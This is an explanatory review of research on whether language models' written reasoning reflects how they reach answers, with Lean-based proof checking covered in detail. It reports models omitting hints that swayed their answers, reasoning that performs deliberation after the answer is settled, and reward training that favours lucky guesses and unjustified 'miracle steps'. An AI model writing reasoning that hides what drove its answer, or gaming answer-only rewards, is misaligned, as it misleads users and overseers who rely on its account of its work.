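One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The new steps never mentioned the professor, but they raised the probability of the hinted answer even when the hint was removed. This indirect effect was clearly present for all three small models and all three sets of questions.

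This is good evidence that such reasoning has some effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning explains the answer well. A one-sided argument for the professor's choice would also have an indirect effect, without telling the reader why the model argued for it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a hint that changed the answer is an important factor, so leaving it out counts as unfaithful.

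Zaman and Srivastava also found that when they sampled Gemma-3-4B 16 times, it mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. They think this suggests that single answers omit the hint because they lack space. But the language model used to detect these mentions had a precision of only 36%, so most of the mentions it reported were false positives, and checking 16 answers gives it many chances to produce one. For two subtler kinds of hint, repeated sampling barely increased the rate of mentions in the small models.

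### When the steps have to do the work

For long calculations, there is a strong argument that the written steps helped produce the answer. If a model can't get the answer in a single pass, reliably gets it right after writing out steps, and has no other source for it, then the text must have carried part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation in complex tasks, and think researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

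All of the argument's conditions matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't compute the cosine in one pass, but it didn't compute it in its written steps either. It guessed the number or took it from the user.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested the argument on short chains of sums with single-digit values, such as finding A when A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, probes could recover B about half the time and A 18% of the time. While it was writing, they recovered B every time and A 97% of the time, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text.

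The model may not use every value that can be read from its activity, so the researchers also copied in activity from a run on a different problem. Copying it at the most recent written steps often switched the final answer to that of the other problem, while copying it at the original question hardly ever did. Together, these results are good evidence that the model calculated as it wrote, though the problems were very simple and the prompt included three worked examples in the required format.

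Whether a problem is too long for one pass also depends on the model, and a larger model may not need the written steps that a smaller one does. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-72B solved more than half of its five-step addition and subtraction problems without writing any steps, while models with about 7 billion weights solved almost none.

Writing text can also help a model when the content of the text is irrelevant. Barez and colleagues mention experiments in which strings of dots let models solve problems they had previously failed, apparently because the extra tokens gave them more computation. So even when a model needs to write something to solve a problem, a researcher has to check whether the content matters.

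### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the models' reasoning at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. The text still read as if the answer were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between how fast the probe improved and how fast the reader of the text did was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond.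 The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

A model that has an answer early may still change it. In Dalton's addition problems, the models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, but did much worse when interrupted partway through. By the halfway point, at most 18.8% of runs in any group had reached an answer that stayed correct from then on. Boppana and colleagues have better evidence that the answers to their easy questions were settled, because stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high used up to 80% fewer tokens with similar accuracy. On the hard questions, it used up to 30% fewer.

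The two positions therefore apply mainly to different problems. The warning that written reasoning isn't an explanation applies most strongly to questions that a model can answer without writing, such as factual recall and short sums, and to prompts that suggest an answer. The argument that the steps help produce the answer applies to calculations too long for the particular model to do in one pass, when it has no hint, remembered answer or easy guess to fall back on. As a first test, a user can ask the model several times for the answer alone. If it is nearly always right, the steps may have been unnecessary.

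Even on a hard problem, some written steps may not affect the answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, and averaged the sizes of the two changes in confidence. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the average was 0.005 or less for about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model. Some of these "decorative" steps were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

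The 35% probably includes steps that the model needed. The test makes the model give its final answer immediately after each step. Early in a long elimination, the model can't yet reach the answer whatever the latest step contains, so even an essential subtraction may score near zero. Later steps scored higher on average, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues also found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a finished solution largely preserved accuracy, but the model may have needed the deleted steps to write the later ones that remained.

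## Making the route trustworthy: training on steps, code and proof checkers

A model's written steps can be invalid or have no effect on its answer, partly because training often rewards only the answer. Developers can try to change this by rewarding the steps too. They can also leave the calculation to a program, or have a proof checker verify the finished argument.

### What a reward for the answer can detect

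An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train with this reward. The model writes several solutions to one problem, and training makes every token more likely in solutions whose reward is above the group's average and less likely in those below it.

Suppose a model writes three solutions to the first section's system, x + y + z = 6, 2x + 3y + z = 11 and x − y + 2z = 5:

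- *Sound elimination.* The row operations are all correct and give (1, 2, 3).
- *Lucky guess.* The solution says that the unknowns are positive whole numbers adding up to 6, so they must be 1, 2 and 3, in that order.
- *Elimination with a slip.* The solution writes 11 − 12 = 1 and ends with (7, 0, −1).

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 2/3. The sound elimination and the lucky guess are both 1/3 above average, so training strengthens the false claim that the numbers "must be" 1, 2 and 3 as much as it strengthens the row operations. The elimination with the slip is 2/3 below average, so training weakens its correct opening lines along with the bad one. The sound elimination starts with the same lines, but it strengthens them by only half as much. Training on this group therefore makes the model less likely to begin an elimination and more likely to guess.

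Training on other problems can correct this. If the 2z in the third equation becomes z, the solution is (4, 1/2, 3/2), which elimination finds and the guess doesn't. Over a whole training set, an outcome reward favours whichever route gets the right answer more often, so it favours valid routes only if invalid ones fail on the training problems. If every training problem had the solution (1, 2, 3), for example, the model would learn to guess.

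### Rewarding the steps

A *process reward* scores each step. In the example, it would penalise the guess, because (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 2) also add up to 6. It would credit the opening lines of the third solution and penalise the line with the slip.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first careful comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using the school math problems of GSM8K. They trained one model by reinforcement learning on final answers and another to imitate solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But when the final answer was correct, the first model's solution contained a faulty step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

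They then trained two *reward models*, separate networks that score a solution as it unfolds. One was trained on people's judgements of each step, and the other only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Using reward models both in training and to pick the best of many solutions cut the rate of faulty steps to 3.8% with the step-trained model and 3.4% with the answer-trained one. Training a reward model on answers alone therefore worked about as well for keeping out faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues suggest that judging the steps was easier for the answer-trained model than working out the answer. This makes sense on GSM8K, because a wrong step in a short sum rarely leads to the right number, but it might not hold where answers are easy to guess.

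OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The reward model learned to predict these labels, and a solution's score was the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. The researchers used these scores to choose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote.

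This is good evidence that step labels help find correct answers. But Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the result doesn't give a step-error rate to compare with the 3.4%. They also used the reward model only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Human labels are expensive, and language models are an imperfect substitute. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four models as step checkers. The models identified the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Giving them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

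### Does rewarding answers also improve the steps?

Most reasoning models are still trained on answers, so it matters whether this training also improves their steps. The dispute began with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped models when k was small, but models without this training caught up or overtook them when given hundreds of attempts. They concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new abilities.

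Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that pass@k counts lucky answers. Their test problems came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so the objection is serious. Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the same model without that training, up to 1,024 attempts.

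They also argued mathematically that if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, GRPO will on average give correct reasoning a positive score and make it more likely. This condition is usually true, but it fails when all the exercises have the solution (1, 2, 3).

In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Youliang Yuan and colleagues found that, after such training, many solutions still reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. Some contained "miracle steps", sudden jumps to the correct result with no derivation, which the researchers linked to memorised answers. They trained another reward model to grade the whole solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. Training with it cut miracle steps by 71% compared with rewarding answers alone.

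These findings are compatible. Training on answers can raise the share of sound solutions and still leave many unsound ones, because the reward does not penalize unsound solutions that reach the right answer. Both studies relied on language models to judge the reasoning, and such judges are often too lenient, so it is uncertain how much flawed reasoning remains. The problem largely disappears where a program can check every step, as when Opedal and colleagues trained models to produce shorter proofs.

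### Training models to recover from a bad start

An outcome reward can also teach a model to correct mistakes if developers start its solutions with an error. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, had another model write a first step with one deliberate error, then trained Qwen3-4B to continue from it. One such step gave each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, which inverts the correct fraction and would make each angle of a square 360 degrees. A model that builds on such a step will usually get the answer wrong and lose the reward, so it earns more by noticing the error.

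They trained versions of the model on clean problems, on calculation errors, on reasoning errors (such as a misapplied rule), and on a mixture of all three. They tested each version on 100 problems, with and without a flawed first step.

| Training | Correct, normal start | Correct, flawed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Clean problems only | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
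| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Mixture | 41% | 24% |

Training on the mixture did as well as clean training on normal problems and 5 points better after a flawed start. Amjith and colleagues call this a substantial improvement but note that the margins of error overlap. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of 5 could easily be chance. They also suggest that clean training makes models more vulnerable to misleading steps, but this is based on a difference of one problem in 100, which could easily be chance too.

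The idea is still plausible, and a larger test would take few resources. The clearest result is that, after clean training, one bad line cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

### Handing the elimination to a program

Training makes sound steps more likely without guaranteeing them. Delegating the calculation to a program gives a guarantee, though only for part of the solution. Suppose the first section's system comes from a shop:

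> A pen, a pad and a clip together cost €6. Two pens, three pads and a clip cost €11. A pen and two clips cost €5 more than a pad.

The model has to write the three equations, with x, y and z for the prices, but a program solves them by elimination, so the result doesn't depend on the model's ability to do arithmetic. If the program uses exact fractions, it will return exactly x = 1, y = 2, z = 3. It will also report if the equations have no solution or more than one.

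Suppose the model swaps two coefficients and writes 3x + 2y + z = 11. The program returns prices of €1.60, €1.80 and €2.60. These prices look reasonable and are the only solution to the equations the program received, so substituting them into those equations confirms them. The mistake shows up only when someone substitutes them into the original problem, where two pens, three pads and a clip come to €11.20 instead of €11. A user should therefore check the result against the original problem, not just the model's equations.

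### Correcting the equations before solving them

Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, built a system called EDCIM that looks for bad translations before the solver runs:

1. A small model, Phi-3, turns a word problem into equations. It does this ten times.
2. A set of rules decides whether the equations are suspicious.
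3. If they are, a stronger model such as GPT-4o receives the problem, the equations and a note on which rules they broke, and writes a new version.
4. SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra, solves the result.

Some rules measure complexity, such as the number of equations or multiplications, and others measure how much the ten attempts differ. None of them compares the equations with the story. The system learns from solved examples which ranges tend to go with errors, so the detector is a heuristic that runs before an algorithm. Our swapped coefficients would pass the complexity rules because the wrong equations have the same form as the right ones, though the model's other attempts might differ from them.

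On DRAW-1K, a collection of algebra word problems, Phi-3 alone got 75.2% right. When GPT-4o corrected the 36% of cases that EDCIM's rules flagged, accuracy rose to 85.7%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 74.4%, with 43% of cases flagged. Using GPT-4o from the start would have given 91.6% on DRAW-1K and 84.4% on GSM8K, so the benefit of EDCIM is lower cost. Yang and colleagues let users choose how readily the rules flag a case, and accuracy increased roughly in line with the share of problems sent to the stronger model.

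They generously count a system of equations with many solutions as correct if one of those solutions is the true answer. A model that replaced the third equation with x + 2y = 5 would get credit because (1, 2, 3) is one of the solutions, even though its equations don't determine the prices.

### When the model and the calculator disagree

After the program returns a value, the model still has to decide whether to use it. The first section described models that adopted answers they had rejected when asked to judge them. Kawada and Kellis also measured how models weigh an outside result against their own opinion. In simplified form, their rule for two competing answers is

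```
final odds = (model's own odds)ʷ × effect of the outside result
```

A reasoner who follows the laws of probability would have w = 1, which gives its prior odds full weight. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. In the earlier example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. If a model initially favours 127 by 9 to 1, and the calculator's report counts 5 to 1 for 137 (both odds are invented), then with w = 1 the model still favours 127 by 1.8 to 1. With w = 0.4, its prior odds shrink to 2.4 to 1 (9^0.4 ≈ 2.4), and it switches to 137.

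The model was also more likely to accept a wrong value if it already assigned that value a fairly high probability. It is therefore less likely to detect a calculator's errors when they match its own usual mistakes than when they are random.

The same tool can even help a weak model and harm a strong one. Kawada and Kellis show that consulting a tool pays only if the tool is right more often than

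```
(alone − misled) / (helped − misled)
```

where "alone" is the model's accuracy without the tool, "helped" its accuracy after a right result and "misled" its accuracy after a wrong one. Take a weak model with 40%, 95% and 10%, and a strong one with 95%, 99% and 30%. The weak model benefits from any tool that is right more than 35% of the time, whereas the strong one needs a tool that is right more than 94% of the time. The formula assumes that the model doesn't adjust its trust to the tool's record.

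For a linear system, the relevant measure is how often the returned value answers the user's question. If the model mistranslates one problem in ten, the value will be right only about 90% of the time, no matter how reliable the elimination software is.

### Proof checkers

Proof checkers such as Lean apply to nearly all of mathematics, whereas a solver handles one kind of problem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this checking, but it usually takes so many steps that a computer is necessary. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain of the proof.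 Hales then led a project that completed a formal proof in 2014.

In Lean, the claim about our three equations looks like this:

```
theorem prices (x y z : ℚ)
    (A : x + y + z = 6)
    (B : 2*x + 3*y + z = 11)
    (C : x - y + 2*z = 5) :
    x = 1 ∧ y = 2 ∧ z = 3 := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;> linarith
```

The lines before "by" state the theorem that if fractions x, y and z satisfy A, B and C, then x = 1 and y = 2 and z = 3. The last line is the proof, which splits the claim into three parts and calls linarith, a routine that looks for multiples of the premises that add up to the equation being proved. For z, it could use 5A − 2B − C. The x and y terms cancel, which leaves z = 30 − 22 − 5 = 3.

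Linarith finds the numbers 5, −2 and −1 by elimination, but a lucky guess would work just as well. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks that the combination gives z = 3 and rejects the proof if any step fails. The search can be as heuristic as one likes, because acceptance follows a fixed procedure. Separating the search from the check puts into practice the old distinction between discovering a result and justifying it. It also removes the main weakness of outcome rewards, since a formal proof with an invalid step can't be accepted unless the checker itself has a fault.

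### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, with proofs verified in Lean. The conjecture concerns *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's *diameter* is the fewest edges needed to travel between its two most distant corners. A cube has diameter 3.

These shapes matter because of linear programming, which is the problem of finding the best point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Each corner of the shape solves the linear system formed by the inequalities that hold there as equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, moves from corner to corner along the edges, usually swapping one equation for another each time. If two corners are many edges apart, the method may need many moves.

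In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a shape with n sides in d dimensions is always at most n − d, as it is for the cube (6 − 3). Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the limit only slightly. Mathematicians turned to the polynomial version of the conjecture, which says that the diameter is always at most some fixed polynomial in n and d. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to prove or disprove it. Experts were divided, and most would not have bet on either answer.

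OpenAI's model proved that no polynomial is large enough. Therefore, the simplex method as theorists traditionally describe it can't run in polynomial time, whatever rule it uses to choose its next corner. Huiberts expects little practical effect because real software differs from that description, for instance by slightly shifting the limits in the inequalities.

Nobody could have confirmed this result by testing an example. Huiberts reports, citing an AI, that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, so no computer could write down even one of its corners. People have to rely on the proof, and the preprint is 57 pages long. Huiberts had not looked at the preprint but believed the result because of the Lean certificate.

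Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the prompt or how far its researchers steered the work. These details would help someone judge how the model reasons or whether it could solve another problem, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on them.

### What the certificate leaves open

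A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. If the theorem about prices contained 3x + 2y + z = 11, Lean would accept a proof that the pen costs €1.60. If its third premise were 3x + 4y + 2z = 18, the premises would contradict each other, since A and B add up to 3x + 4y + 2z = 17. Any statement follows from contradictory premises, so Lean would accept a proof that the pen costs €1,000.

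Subtler mismatches arise from definitions and the order of words. In Lean's main library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a formula with an unguarded division may not mean what a mathematician expects. A disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has to show that for every polynomial, some polytope exceeds it. A formal statement that allowed a different polynomial for each polytope would be about something trivial, because any single diameter is below some polynomial. Checking for these mismatches takes far less work than reading 57 pages of proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject.

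OpenAI's earlier release, in October 2026, shows why this matters. It contained 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Three of the papers without such code have been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of slip that spoils a cofactor expansion. OpenAI had warned in its release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release.

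According to theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting the Xena post on the social network Mastodon, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had only said that the code went with the papers, so this wasn't deception. But a reader who saw "Lean" and looked no further would have believed that the checker had confirmed more than it had. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, a few days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to the Xena post, the necessary tests had still not been done systematically.

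The checker can also have faults. Xena mentions a bug in Lean that affected its soundness, its guarantee against accepting false theorems. The risk for a given proof is small, and independently written checkers can recheck it. Lean also lets authors mark a missing proof with the placeholder "sorry" or add assumptions, so a careful reader lists everything a theorem depends on before trusting it.

Lean's acceptance doesn't mean that anyone understands the proof, either. Mathematicians usually want to know why a statement is true and whether the idea behind the proof works elsewhere. They have only begun to work this out for the Hirsch result. Kalai says the mathematician Jesús De Loera is planning an online seminar to study the new results on linear programming.

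### Checking one step at a time

Most solutions never become formal proofs, because formalising a whole argument takes a lot of work. Checking single steps takes less. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can do this. It split the published solutions to 3,015 exercises from a classic textbook of calculus and analysis into 26,116 small tasks, or gaps. Each gap supplies everything established so far and one statement to prove in Lean. For our elimination, a gap might supply y − z = −1 and −2y + z = −1 and require a proof that z = 3.

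The models had eight attempts at each gap and eight at each complete exercise. The table gives results on a sample of 280 gaps, each from a different exercise.

| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 14% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68% | 5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 40% | 6% |

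The last model is a small one built specially for Lean, and every general model beat it on single steps.

Accumulated errors would explain much of the difference between the columns. An exercise has 8.7 gaps on average, and a model that proves each with probability 88% would prove all of them only about a third of the time. Whole exercises are even harder because the model has to find the intermediate statements itself and fit the entire proof into 8,192 tokens, the same limit as for a single gap. The two leading models tied on single steps but not on whole exercises, so putting a proof together seems to be a partly separate skill.

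ProofGap doesn't test some of the skills a checker of everyday reasoning would need. Its steps are already in formal language, so models don't have to translate them. Xie and colleagues also point out that the benchmark doesn't test whether models can spot invalid steps. Lean has verified a proof for every gap, so whenever a model fails, it has failed to prove a valid step.

This limits how step checking can feed back into training. Xie and colleagues describe systems that already use formal tools to label steps for process rewards or to choose between solutions. When Lean accepts a step, the label is only as reliable as the step's translation into Lean. When the prover finds no proof, the step or its translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak. A process reward that treated every unproved step as an error would therefore penalise a good deal of sound reasoning. On these textbook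 steps, even the best models would have wrongly flagged about one valid step in eight.
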